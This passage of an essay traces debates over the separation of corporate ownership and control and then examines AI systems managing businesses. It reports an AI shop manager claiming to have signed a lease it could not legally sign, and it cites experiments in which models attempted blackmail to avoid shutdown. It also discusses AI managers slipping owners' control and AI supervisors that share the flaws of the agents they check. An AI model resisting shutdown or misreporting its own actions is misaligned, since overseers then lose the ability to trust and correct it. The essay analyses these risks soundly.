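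Burnham used the word "managers" more narrowly than most writers. In his example of a car company, the managers are the production managers, plant superintendents and others who organise the materials, machines and labour. A separate group of finance-executives, often the best-paid officials, sets prices, bargains over wages and raises money. Finance-capitalists, such as bankers and many of the directors, have interests in many companies and may sacrifice this company's profits to another's. Stockholders collect dividends. Burnham argued that a factory needs the managers' work to make cars but could run perfectly well without financiers or stockholders.

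Burnham thought that Berle and Means had confused managers with finance-executives. In his view, the people they described as choosing their own successors were mostly finance-executives, who were often controlled by banks. But he misreported their figures by including companies that an investor controlled through a legal device in the 65 per cent he called management-controlled.

More fundamentally, Burnham denied that ownership and control can separate. He argued that someone who cannot keep strangers out of a house does not really own it. By the same reasoning, he called ownership without control "a meaningless fiction" and concluded that whoever controls a factory is its owner. This conclusion depends partly on how he chose to use the word "ownership". Shareholders who cannot choose a board still receive dividends, and Burnham admitted that this gave them ownership "of a very subordinate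 kind".

He claimed that power and income cannot stay apart for long, because the people who control production will eventually take the income too. He compared managers to the Mayors of the Palace in early medieval France. These were the king's chief servants, who gradually took over the government and kept the kings as puppets, until one mayor made himself king.

Burnham did not think American managers had reached this point. The great capitalist families could still dismiss a rebellious manager, though many now spent their time on yachts and beaches. He expected managers to win within about fifty years of the First World War, by controlling a state that owned the major industries.

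### What happened to the predictions

In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), George Orwell listed Burnham's forecasts that the war had disproved. Burnham had expected Germany to win, and to leave the Soviet Union alone until it had beaten Britain. He had also expected the Soviet Union to break apart. By the winter of 1944, with Soviet armies advancing through eastern Europe, he was predicting that they would conquer all of Eurasia. Orwell noticed that each forecast extended whatever was happening when Burnham made it.

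Orwell did not think these mistakes disproved the theory. He agreed that individual shareholders were losing importance and that technicians and bureaucrats were gaining it, but he thought Burnham greatly overestimated how quickly and completely such changes would happen. Orwell made the same mistake when he described capitalism as "now obviously doomed".

Burnham's economic predictions were no more accurate. His fifty years ended in the 1960s, with most American industry still in private hands. He had thought that capitalism could not end mass unemployment, but American unemployment was below 4 per cent in 1966. The Soviet Union, his most advanced example, collapsed in 1991, and Russia then sold much of its industry to private owners. He also wrote that people could no longer build fortunes like those of the old capitalist families, but Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have since done so.

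Even Nazi Germany fitted Burnham's theory poorly. According to *The New Elite*, a chapter in a 2025 biography of Burnham, the Marxist economist Paul Sweezy pointed out that German industrialists' profit margins had returned to or exceeded their pre-Depression level. By Burnham's own test of who had the biggest incomes, the capitalists had kept their position.

Burnham was closer to the truth about American executives, who did use their control of companies to get much larger incomes. But they took most of this pay in shares and options, which made them owners in the ordinary sense, whereas he had expected them to make private ownership obsolete.

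### Who decides what, and who decides how

Dwight Macdonald, who had belonged to the Trotskyist movement with Burnham, attacked the inference that managers are in charge because they are necessary. *The Burnhamian Revolution* (Macdonald, 1942), a review in *Partisan Review*, distinguished the people who decide what to do from those who decide how to do it. Burnham had relied on this distinction himself when he refused to count chemists and most engineers as managers, because they use their skills within a policy that managers set. Macdonald applied it to the managers. If a dictator or an owner tells them what to produce, they are skilled technicians too, and their masters can find plenty of obedient ones.

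Burnham argued that managers in Germany and Russia decided in practice who could enter a factory. Macdonald replied that by this test foremen were the ruling class in America, since they decided who got into the plant. Burnham also observed that when the secret police removed a manager, another manager took his place. Macdonald answered that when an American employer fires a worker, another worker takes the job, and nobody concludes that workers rule the United States. The sociologist Max Weber had similarly pointed out that slaves do not rule the economies that depend on them.

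Doing necessary work gives people power only if they can refuse to do it and would be hard to replace. OpenAI's staff met both conditions in November 2023, when they threatened to leave together. A Soviet factory manager whom the police could send to a camp could not refuse to work and was not hard to replace.

Macdonald accepted that American managers were in a stronger position than managers under Hitler and Stalin, who were "no absentee owners". Stockholders could not control the big corporation, so its management had some power of its own. This supports the claim that power passes from shareholders to managers, but only for the executives at the top, most of whom Burnham had refused to call managers. A plant superintendent takes instructions from head office however many shareholders the company has.

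Macdonald thought Burnham gave up his thesis when he wrote that managers and state officials had largely merged, and that it made little difference which group one called the rulers. Orwell considered this a secondary error, which Burnham corrected in his next book. It becomes the main error when the question is who the small ruling group is, rather than whether such a group will rule everyone else.

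### Managers and large owners as one class

The sociologist C. Wright Mills denied that power had passed from owners to managers. Mills and Gerth had criticised Burnham in *A Marx for the Managers* (1942), soon after his book came out. In *The Power Elite* (1956), Mills argued that chief executives and the very rich "are not two distinct and clearly segregated groups". In the early 1950s, 45 per cent of American executives owned shares, compared with 0.2 per cent of unskilled workers. In 1949, about 165,000 people, roughly one adult in a thousand, received 42 per cent of all dividends paid to individuals. Executives took part of their pay in stock, sat on one another's boards and rose by winning the approval of people already at the top.

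Mills printed letters from 1945 about whether to invite General George Marshall, the wartime head of the American army, onto the board of General Motors. Lammot du Pont, whose family company was a large shareholder, opposed the idea, partly because Marshall owned no stock. Alfred Sloan, General Motors' chairman, mostly agreed but thought Marshall's friends in Washington might be useful. A large owner and a senior manager were choosing directors together, and neither seems to have thought of consulting the other shareholders. On Mills's account, the scattering of shares takes power from small shareholders and leaves it with large shareholders and executives, who have the same interests.

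The figures explain why executives would want high profits and secure property rights. They do not show who could dismiss whom at a particular company, because an executive can own a fortune in shares and still hold only a tiny fraction of the firm. Mills did not think it mattered much who could dismiss whom. When the financier Robert Young ousted William White, a career railwayman, as head of the New York Central Railroad, Mills asked whether the result made any difference. Which rich man ran the railroad may not have mattered to the country, but the result decided who held power in the firm.

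Mills and Means can therefore both be right. A single class may supply nearly all the people who run large companies, while its members compete for control of each company and sometimes lose.

### Decisions that no executive can remake

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, in *The New Industrial State* (1967), thought that top executives had much less power than they seemed to. Designing a car takes knowledge of metallurgy, engineering, purchasing, labour relations, styling and selling. No company can count on finding a genius who has mastered them all, so it trains ordinary people "narrowly and deeply" and combines what they know. Galbraith called these people the technostructure. According to The New Republic's *Government and the Corporations*, he included everyone who brings "specialized knowledge, talent or experience to group decision-making".

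Burnham thought that managers give orders to specialists, whereas Galbraith thought that the specialists' joint conclusions largely bind the managers. To remake such a decision, an executive would have to know everything the group knew. Suppose that a plan for a new car depends on judgements in ten fields, and that a very able chief executive has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right in each. The chief executive will get all ten right only about 11 per cent of the time. Appointing a second group to check the first would give the decision to different specialists. According to The Nation's *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic*, Galbraith believed that control passes completely once it passes to the organisation.

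"Completely" overstates the specialists' power. A chief executive who cannot redesign the car can still cancel it, choose between two designs or replace the head of engineering. Macdonald's distinction applies here too, since the specialists mostly decide how to do what someone else has chosen. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books countered Galbraith by arguing that the top officers control the typical big corporation and select its board.

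The takeovers of the 1980s are further evidence against Galbraith. *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?* (Skidelsky, 1996) explains that the technostructure's chief aims were supposed to be its own security and the growth of the firm. But more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 lost their independence in that decade, and a buyer could close a laboratory without understanding any of the work done there. A fifty-year retrospective on the economics blog Digitopoly (2017) found Galbraith's worries about corporate power largely wrong. Specialists have a great deal of real authority over what goes into a decision, but they could not protect their own jobs from buyers who knew much less.

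### Power lost to the corporation

The sociologist James Coleman argued in the 1970s that people lose power to the corporation itself. Someone who owns a fishing boat can decide where it goes and keep the catch. Coleman took from Berle and Means the idea that modern organisations separate these two rights. Investors and members lose power because they hand over the right to use their resources in return for larger benefits.

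Lawyers long ago had to work out how something other than a living person could hold such rights. *Corporate Organizations*, an encyclopedia article that draws on Coleman's work, describes the medieval problem of who owned a church's property. The priest was an unsuitable owner because he might die or move away. One solution was to treat the church's patron saint as the owner. Eventually people accepted that the church itself, as a body independent of its members and leaders, owned the property.

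Coleman (1981), in *Authority*, describes how organisations come to act. Authority begins when people transfer control over some of their own actions to someone else, as employees do in return for a wage. If they transfer it to a company, they must also let the company pass it on to agents, because companies can only act through natural persons. The authority then belongs to a position rather than a person, so when a plant manager retires, it passes to the next plant manager.

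If natural persons carry out all of a company's acts, it is hard to maintain that the company has power but no person does. Some of its agents must be deciding how to use what the members gave up. They hold this power only while they keep their posts, but a person can hold power through an office, as kings did through one that outlived them.

Coleman's account shows why the agents may gain less power than the members lose, so that the total power people hold can fall. Suppose that a thousand investors set up a company whose charter forbids it to sell its land without the consent of 90 per cent of them. Each investor has given up the power to sell a plot, but no director has gained it. If fewer than 90 per cent of them consent to a sale, nobody can sell the land, even though nobody decided to keep it.

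Employees also never permanently give up control over their actions. Coleman calls this control inalienable because employees can stop obeying at any time. Every company with human staff therefore depends to some extent on their cooperation.

### A decision that nobody wanted

Burnham warned that it is a metaphor to say that a group decides something, because groups do not have minds or wills as individuals do. An individualist goes further, holding that every company decision is really some person's act. The hardest cases for this view are decisions that no committee member could have made or blocked alone.

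Suppose a committee of nine must decide whether to build a plant. Under the company's rules, the committee votes separately on whether there is enough demand, whether the technology works and whether the company has the money. If all three answers are yes, the company builds it.

| | Enough demand? | Technology works? | Enough money? | Own view of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
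| Three others | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| The last three | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Committee's vote | Yes, 6 to 3 | Yes, 6 to 3 | Yes, 6 to 3 | No vote taken |

The company builds the plant even though all nine members think it should not. No member could have stopped it alone, because one changed vote would still leave a five-to-four majority. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members.

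The individualist can reply that the outcome consists of 27 votes, each cast by a person, under a rule that other people wrote. Any two members who voted yes on the same question could have stopped the plant by voting no. The board could also have overruled the committee. People therefore jointly had the power to prevent the plant but did not use it.

This reply is right about power but not about choice. Every step was somebody's act, yet nobody chose the result. The nine members never voted on the plant itself, so they may not have known that they all agreed. Lukes's condition for group power matters here, because people who do not know that they agree may be unable to act together. Whoever wrote the voting rule may have had more influence over the plant than anyone on the committee.

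### The company with nobody in it

In *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986), the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that buys back all its own shares, then automates its staff and finally its management. No people are left, but the corporation still owns property, makes contracts and sells its products.

When a company buys back its shares, each remaining shareholder gains a larger part of the vote, because a company cannot vote shares that it holds in itself. Someone with 1 million of 100 million shares begins with 1 per cent of the votes and has more than half once the company has bought more than 98 million of the others. Whoever holds the last share can elect the entire board. The shareholders therefore keep complete power until the company buys that share, when they lose all of it.

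The directors then hold the power, and they can fill vacancies on the board themselves. This is the most complete separation of ownership and control, since the directors no longer answer to even a nominal owner. Many universities and charities have no shareholders and a board that chooses its own members, as OpenAI's non-profit did.

Automating the staff strengthens the directors because the company no longer needs the consent of employees, who could resign. Galbraith's specialists also lose their influence over decisions once the directors can get the same knowledge without them. The directors do not gain that influence, however, if they come to depend just as heavily on the machines.

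When the directors automate the management as well, they might keep the right to overrule it. They hold the power of the firm as long as they understand enough to use that right, but they have only formal authority if they approve every decision because they can no longer judge it. The firm may therefore still have directors after everyone has lost power over it, and people might not notice when that happens.

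Suppose that the last director does leave, ignoring the legal rule that directors must be natural persons. The company closes a factory and opens another. The theories differ about who, if anyone, has power over it:

| View | What it implies about the empty company |
|---|---|
| Burnham | No group of managers controls access or takes the income. Since the police and courts keep outsiders away from the property, the people who control the state have the final say. |
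| Macdonald | Power lies with whoever can change what the company is for. If nobody can, the machines only carry out an old instruction. |
| Mills | The firm has left the hands of the propertied class, though it still depends on the laws that protect property. |
| Galbraith | Power follows knowledge, so either the machines hold it or the rule applied only to people. |
| Coleman | The company keeps the rights that people gave it, but it can use them only if machines can replace the natural persons it needed as agents. |
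| The individualist | Only people outside the company, such as legislators or judges, have power over it. If they cannot stop it either, it has effects but nobody has power over it. |

The founders or programmers set the company's aims, but they no longer hold the power because they can no longer change those aims. Abizadeh's test is whether the result would follow a person's wishes if those wishes changed. They fail it because the company would carry on as before if they came to want something different. They had power over the company when they designed it, just as a person who leaves money to a trust has power when signing the will.

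The remaining disagreement is about whether a machine that closes a factory has made a decision, and it can persist even when both sides agree on every fact about what the company does and who could stop it. If the machine has made a decision, then power, defined as the ability to make a firm's major decisions, can exist without a human holder. Someone who thinks a decision requires a person's judgement will describe the closure as something that happened to the company, like a flood.

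The history of shareholders and managers cannot settle this. It shows that power need not follow legal title, since the Pennsylvania Railroad's managers ran the company while owning very little of it. It also shows that when shareholders lose power, it may go to people other than managers. But in each case, at the railroad, Airgas and OpenAI, some people could have decided differently.

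## What changes when the managers are AI systems

The argument against shareholder power ends with the claim that AI systems will take over managers' power if they take over managers' work. So far they do only part of that work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) reports that companies let AI agents process insurance claims, manage inventory and trade securities, but rarely have them analyse complex business decisions independently. In a survey cited in the paper, even among the companies furthest ahead with such agents, only 54 per cent of respondents were pursuing uses in which AI both decides and acts. A few experimenters have gone further and appointed an AI manager, a system that makes decisions a company's executives would otherwise make.

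### Businesses run by AI

In the best-documented trial, held in 2025, the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, put Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude had to maintain the inventory and set prices, and Anthropic hoped it would avoid bankruptcy. The shopkeeper, which they named Claudius, lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular human help.

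In a second phase, the experimenters gave Claudius newer models, a record of each item's cost, and procedures requiring it to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared and that the business opened in New York and London. Claudius was still easy to mislead. It was ready to sign an onion contract that a 1958 American law forbids, and it offered a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

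Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests for lenient treatment of customers. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and free items halved. But Seymour approved about eight such requests for every one it refused. It tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole price instead of part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money despite Seymour. Both agents ran on the same model, so the supervisor shared many of the weaknesses of the agent it supervised.

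Andon Labs then tried larger businesses. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, ran a café with a budget of $21,000. It arranged electricity, permits and wholesale accounts, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 in roughly its first month. Some of that spending was on setup. An Andon Labs employee said Mona made the odd orders because it lost track of purchases once they dropped out of the limited text it could process at one time.

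*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the newest trial, which allowed no human help. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. After 77 hours, all fifteen had lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, having spent little and sold nothing. Three days is too short to judge a new business, and many human founders would also have lost money.

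Despite these results, the start-up Skyfall AI plans to buy a company and give an AI the authority to double that company's revenue, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026).

### Who could switch the manager off

An AI agent called Luna, which runs mainly on Claude, manages a San Francisco shop named Andon Market. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day about prices, orders and schedules, most of them without human input. Luna also watches the staff through security cameras. After seeing a worker on the phone during a slow hour, it tightened the rules in the employee handbook.

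In August 2026 Luna moved to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Someone first had to tell it to look up the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Humans then reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026).

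In Means's terms, Luna manages the shop and Andon Labs controls it, because Andon Labs can overrule or replace Luna. This is a counterexample to the claim that power goes to whoever does the managers' work. But control is easier to keep here because the shop has a single owner who watches closely and can afford to lose money. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. The owners of a large and profitable company would have less reason to interfere, and they would need to understand much more before they did.

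### Which ties still bind

Shareholders give executives shares and options so that both gain from the same decisions. An AI manager needs no salary and gets no pleasure from a grander office, so the perks in Jensen and Meckling's model disappear, but the residual loss remains. Claudius and Seymour gave away the shop's money without gaining anything, and Anthropic suspects that their training to be helpful made them too kind to customers. A bonus would not have prevented this, but better instructions reduced it. Instructions still leave gaps. Anthropic appointed Seymour to stop the discounts, and Seymour cut them but then granted refunds that cost more.

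Executives also have a reason to do well because future employers will look at their record. An AI manager has no future salary to protect, but its developer can lose customers. Suppose 1,000 companies each pay a developer $1 million a year for an AI manager, which then wastes $100 million at one of them. If only that company leaves, the developer loses $1 million a year. If a tenth of its customers leave after hearing the news, it loses $100 million a year. The concern for reputation therefore shifts from the manager to the developer, and its strength depends on publicity and on whether customers can tell a bad decision from bad luck.

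AI managers should be much easier to dismiss because they have no severance pay and no friends on the board. By contrast, Taylor estimates that boards have acted as if replacing a human chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. But a new copy of the same model will make the same mistakes, and a company that has let its human managers go may have nobody who can judge a different model.

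The AI might also resist being shut down. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites experiments in which models attempted blackmail, under certain conditions, to prevent a shutdown. An AI system can behave this way without fearing dismissal if it is pursuing a goal that it can reach only while it is running.

The threat of takeover disciplines human managers because they want to keep their jobs. It will not deter an AI manager that is indifferent to being replaced, though it may still worry the human directors. A takeover can still correct bad management quickly after the fact if the buyer has a better system to install. AI managers must therefore differ from one another, since a bidder who would use the same model as the target has little to offer.

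Legal duties do not bind an AI manager directly. It has no property to lose in a lawsuit, and courts cannot disqualify it from office or send it to prison. The duties of care and loyalty stay with the human directors and officers, who may be less involved in decisions than before. Luna has no relatives to favor when it awards contracts, but AI managers raise a new loyalty problem because a developer may sell them to a company's competitors or compete with the company itself.

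Monitoring could improve most. A company can record every message an AI manager sends and every document it consults. Before appointing an AI manager, the company can also test a copy of the system on a hundred imaginary merger proposals, changing one fact at a time to see what affects its answers. No board can do that with a human candidate, but the tests are useful only if the system behaves the same way outside them.

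Directors would also struggle to read the records. If an AI manager makes 1,000 decisions a day and a director can review 20 an hour, checking them all would take 50 hours each day. The board will need other AI systems to do most of the checking. If one checker misses a certain kind of mistake 20 per cent of the time, two independent checkers would both miss it only 4 per cent of the time, but two copies of the same model might both miss it nearly 20 per cent of the time. Seymour's approval of so many of Claudius's requests shows that this risk is real.

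### Who sets the aims

Arbel and colleagues trace an AI manager's aims to its training, the instructions of the company that deploys it, users' requests and the memories it accumulates, and they argue that no human fully controls or observes the result. Shareholders can influence these aims by electing directors, and the board can adopt a general objective. But somebody has to turn "increase the company's long-term value" into instructions about how much risk to take, when to close a plant and which decisions to refer upwards. Whoever does this may have more real authority than the board.

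That person might be a human chief executive who stays on when most of the other managers have gone. Executives have always depended on subordinates who could refuse to cooperate, and the threat of mass resignation reversed the OpenAI board's decision to fire its chief executive in November 2023. AI staff cannot leave for another job, and if they do whatever the chief executive asks, the chief executive gains power over the company even though AI does more of its work. The board and the shareholders would then also lose a source of warnings.

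The developer has a different kind of influence, since it trains the model, decides which instructions the model will refuse, and can update it. Anthropic's training affected the shop's profits, but this is weak evidence of power because nobody at Anthropic wanted Claudius to give discounts. By Abizadeh's test, the developer has power over a client company if the company's decisions would change to follow the developer's wishes. A developer that could make its model favour certain suppliers without clients noticing would have such power.

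Means's account of control could include the developer of an AI manager, since it covers banks that can dictate to a company in their debt. The developer could be in a similar position if the company could not function without the developer's model. If moving to a rival's model would cost the company $30 million, the developer could demand almost that much extra, in money or other concessions, before the company would do better to leave.

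Competition limits this power. The company can use models from two developers, or run a model on its own computers, where the developer cannot change or withdraw it. It can also insist on a contract requiring notice of updates. A developer is therefore most likely to gain control where one model is far better than the others, or where a company has let its own knowledge of the business lapse. British law uses the term "shadow director" for an outsider whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. A developer could in principle become one, but a model's answer to a client's question is hardly an instruction from its developer.

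### What the law allows

Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, which keeps AI systems off the board. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person and lets other companies fill the remaining seats. An AI system is neither a natural person nor a company, so it cannot be a director. But it could do most of the work for a company that serves as a director alongside a human.

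Boards have broad freedom to delegate. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a shareholder objected to a contract that entitled a chief executive to a large payment if the board interfered unreasonably with how he ran the company. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had not abdicated their authority, since an informed decision to delegate is a matter of business judgment. A board could therefore probably let an AI system run most of a business if the board stayed informed and could step in.

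Approving whatever the system proposes would be riskier. British directors have a duty to exercise independent judgment. Delaware's protection for directors who rely in good faith on reports was written with people in mind, and it is unclear how far it covers an AI system's output.

The law also makes AI managers depend on people for routine business. Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, although the law required a human notary, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

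The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way round these limits in 2014. He used the limited liability company, or LLC, an American type of business that needs no board and whose members can write most of its rules. A founder sets up an LLC, signs an agreement that it will act on a piece of software's output, transfers assets to it and then resigns as its only member. The result would be close to Dan-Cohen's company with nobody in it. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for about 90 days. Bayern argued that the founding agreement could override this rule in some states, but critics doubt that courts would accept this.

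Arbel and colleagues want legislators to create a legal form called the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. The owner would give a secure digital certificate to a top AI manager, which could grant other AI systems limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to a certain sum. No contract or payment would count as the A-corp's act without the certificate. An injured person could then trace any act to a human owner, and could sue the A-corp for assets that its AI systems need, such as money and computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the threat of losing these assets to make the systems careful, even if obeying the law is not one of their goals.

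The A-corp would replace some of the legal pressure that AI managers escape, but it would mainly protect outsiders. Arbel and colleagues predict that A-corps will come to pursue the goals of their top AI managers, because managers will share authority only with systems that have the same goals. Those goals need not match the owners'. Owners would still have control in Means's sense if they could cancel the certificate at any time. Otherwise, they would be nominal owners.

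If nobody can identify a company's owner, property law may supply a new one. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that keeps collecting subscriptions and paying its bills after all record of its owner is lost. He argues that the first person to gain access to the software and take charge of it should usually become its owner, partly so that someone pays tax on the income. Under his proposal, the law would treat a business without people more as abandoned property than as a new holder of power.

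### A private adviser for the chief executive

AI could weaken a board just by advising a human chief executive, without making any decisions itself. In Ferreira and Li's model, a chief executive who finds a possible deal but tries and fails to assess it can ask the directors for help. The directors are good at such problems, but helping distracts them from other duties. Asking also reveals that the chief executive could not assess the deal alone, and a board that is free to act will then look for someone better. Shareholders set the bonus for a successful deal and decide how independent the board is, which determines the chief executive's risk of dismissal.

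In the example Ferreira and Li use for their diagrams, a successful deal is worth 1, and to the chief executive the bonus is worth 0.040 and keeping the job 0.048. Asking the board gives a 60 per cent chance of earning the bonus, while hiding the problem gives none. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.040 = 0.024, or half the value of the job. The chief executive will ask only if the risk of being dismissed for it is at most 50 per cent, so shareholders choose a board friendly enough to keep the risk within that limit.

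Now suppose that the chief executive can privately consult an AI system that solves 20 per cent of these problems. Asking the board then adds only 40 percentage points to the chance of a bonus. Shareholders have to make the board friendlier, and because a safer job is more attractive, they can also cut the bonus, to 0.033. Asking is now worth 0.4 × 0.033, or about 0.013, so the chief executive accepts a risk of only 28 per cent. The formulas give these results:

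| | Bonus | Risk of dismissal after asking for help | Overall chance of dismissal | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.040 | 50% | 25% | 1.565 |
| AI solves some problems alone | 0.033 | 28% | 14% | 1.563 |
| AI also makes the chief executive better at assessing deals | 0.027 | 23% | 8% | 1.700 |

In the second case, the weaker board costs the firm about 0.1 per cent of its profit. In the third, the chief executive is even safer, but the firm earns nearly 9 per cent more than it did without AI. These figures are illustrative, not estimates, but they show that shareholders can lose much of their control over a chief executive and still become richer.

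Giving the directors AI as well reduces the effect. The effect would reverse only if AI improved the directors' abilities considerably more than the chief executive's. In a summary for ECGI, Ferreira writes that he thinks this is unlikely because chief executives use AI every day, while most independent directors work part-time.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The first is that the chief executive is human and consults the AI secretly. If directors could read these exchanges, they would learn about the failed assessment, and the chief executive would have less reason to hide it. The board must also solve problems better than the AI, or the chief executive has no reason to ask the board for help. Finally, Ferreira and Li assume controlling shareholders who can choose the board they want. In a company with widely held shares, there may be nobody to adjust the board's independence.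 The chief executive might then stop asking for help, and the directors would know less about the business they oversee.

Ferreira and Li also consider an AI that can find deals by itself, which is closer to an AI manager. Once the AI is good enough at finding deals, shareholders do best to stop paying for the chief executive's effort, and both the bonus and the board's monitoring fall to zero.

### Cheaper monitoring and cheaper votes

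AI could also give power back to shareholders by making it cheaper to watch managers and campaign against them. In the earlier example of the Pennsylvania Railroad, only a holder of more than 1 per cent of the shares could profit from paying for a $1 million campaign alone. If AI cut the cost to $100,000, a holder of more than 0.1 per cent could profit. The railroad's largest shareholder, with 0.34 per cent, would have gained $240,000 instead of losing $660,000. Many more holders could then profit from acting alone, though free-riding would remain because each would still prefer someone else to pay.

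Fagan gives another reason to expect owners to gain. Owners delegate to managers because nobody can write rules in advance for every situation. A manager told to buy materials at a fixed price, for example, would miss the chance to pay less when the market fell. As software becomes able to calculate such decisions, owners can write rules for it into the company's charter or contracts, and they need a manager's discretion less. The argument fits a newsletter better than a large company, and Fagan accepts that no corporation today does without managerial discretion. It also fits systems that follow fixed rules better than agents like Luna, which companies use because they can deal with situations that nobody foresaw.

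Large investors have begun to use AI to help decide how to vote their shares. In January 2026 JPMorgan Chase's asset-management arm said it would stop using outside proxy advisers in the United States. Its AI platform, Proxy IQ, analyses data from company meetings and makes recommendations to its portfolio managers. An investor with such a system can examine thousands of ballots without hiring a large stewardship team or following the same two advisers as other investors.

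Sadowsky (2026), in *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance*, argues that using AI to decide votes moves judgment to an earlier stage, when people choose the model, its data and how much weight it gives each fact. Sadowsky, who sits on several boards, imagines a system that confuses a company's chair with an executive of the same name who was involved in a scandal elsewhere. The board may learn of the error only from the votes, and it would have no analyst to call beforehand. Proxy advisers make mistakes too, but they publish their policies, and companies know whom to complain to.

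AI might also vote on behalf of individual savers, few of whom have used pass-through voting. Fulay and colleagues propose that each saver answer questions, some open-ended, about their views and update the answers from time to time. A language model then estimates the probability that the saver would support each proposal. The fund weights these estimates by the amount each saver has invested and adds them up. It can split its votes in the same proportions or cast them all with the majority.

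The way a fund combines estimates of its savers' views can decide how it votes. Suppose three savers have invested $60, $30 and $10, and the model estimates their chances of supporting a proposal at 55, 20 and 90 per cent. The average, weighted by investment, is 48 per cent, so a fund that votes with the majority would oppose the proposal. If the fund first turns each estimate into a yes or a no, savers with 70 per cent of the money are in favour, and the fund would support the proposal. The savers' views are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the method has some power over the vote.

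Fulay and colleagues also suggest that AI representatives could eventually vote as savers would if they had the time and knowledge to study each proposal. This could produce better votes, but it makes the representative hard to hold to account, because a saver who objects to a vote may be told that a better-informed version of themselves would have agreed. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that the models may predict some groups' views less accurately than others', and that savers who hand over every vote may lose interest in how companies are run and become less able to judge it.

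Owners who use AI representatives to vote their shares delegate twice, first to the people or systems that run the company and then to the system that is supposed to hold them to account. The second delegation is useful as long as the representative is independent of whoever runs the company. If the company's AI manager and the owners' AI representatives are copies of the same model, the representatives may find the manager's proposals convincing for the same reasons the manager did. The owners could change their instructions or withdraw the votes at any time, but they would first have to notice that something was wrong.

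## Whether owning shares would keep people in charge of AI-run firms

If AI systems managed most companies, people could still own all the shares. In one hopeful view of the future, people would do little useful work but would own the factories, the computers and the AI systems, so they would live on the profits and stay in charge. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, thinks this is possible but unlikely in a competitive economy. He argues that owners have little control over their companies and that they would not keep most of the wealth for long.

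### Owners who cannot follow the business

Millidge's argument about control runs as follows:

1. Owners have little control over the companies they invest in, because managers know the business far better and concentrate on it, while investors spread their attention over many companies.
2. The control that owners do have is mostly "downside protection", meaning that they can stop the worst abuses.
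3. AI managers would widen the gap. They would be faster and better informed than human owners, would coordinate better with one another, and would work in new industries that people find hard to understand.
4. So people might keep nominal ownership while AI systems held the practical power.

Owners have little control over large American and British companies whose shares are spread among many people. They often do have control where a family or founder holds the votes, and many AI start-ups are private companies with few owners. A founder who watches an AI manager closely could keep control, as Andon Labs does at Luna's shop, but then only a few people would be in charge.

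Downside protection is also more significant than it sounds, because it can include the power to dismiss the management, which is control in Means's sense. Its usefulness in an AI-run company would depend on whether the owners could recognise a crisis when it came.

The step about AI managers needs the further assumption that they want something different from the owners. A manager who is faster and better informed can get away with more, but this harms owners only if their goals differ. Clients benefit from having a lawyer who knows more than they do, as long as the lawyer is on their side. Owners could also use their own AI systems to watch the managers. Millidge accepts that systems strictly aligned with human instructions would be relatively safe, and he sees little direct economic incentive to build any other kind. He expects independent systems to arise from mistakes, from hostile people,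 or from companies gradually giving their systems more freedom under economic pressure.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains where that pressure would come from. As AI systems get better at decisions about investment and supplies, companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind those that give it up. Investors will prefer AI-run companies because these can grow faster. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One has people check its major decisions and grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other does without these checks and grows by 8 per cent. After twenty years, the company with human oversight makes up 36 per cent of their combined value. Its investors could have earned more by moving their money to the other company, so owners seeking higher returns help to reduce their own control.

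The pressure to reduce human oversight that Kulveit and colleagues describe depends on oversight costing more than it saves. So far it often saves more, since AI agents recently ran fifteen businesses without human help and all of them lost money. The pressure would grow as AI managers made fewer costly mistakes.

### How quickly the owners' share would shrink

Millidge also compares people to the landowning aristocrats who held nearly all the capital before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats could have paid for the factories and railways, but within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, often to industrialists who had started with a small loan.

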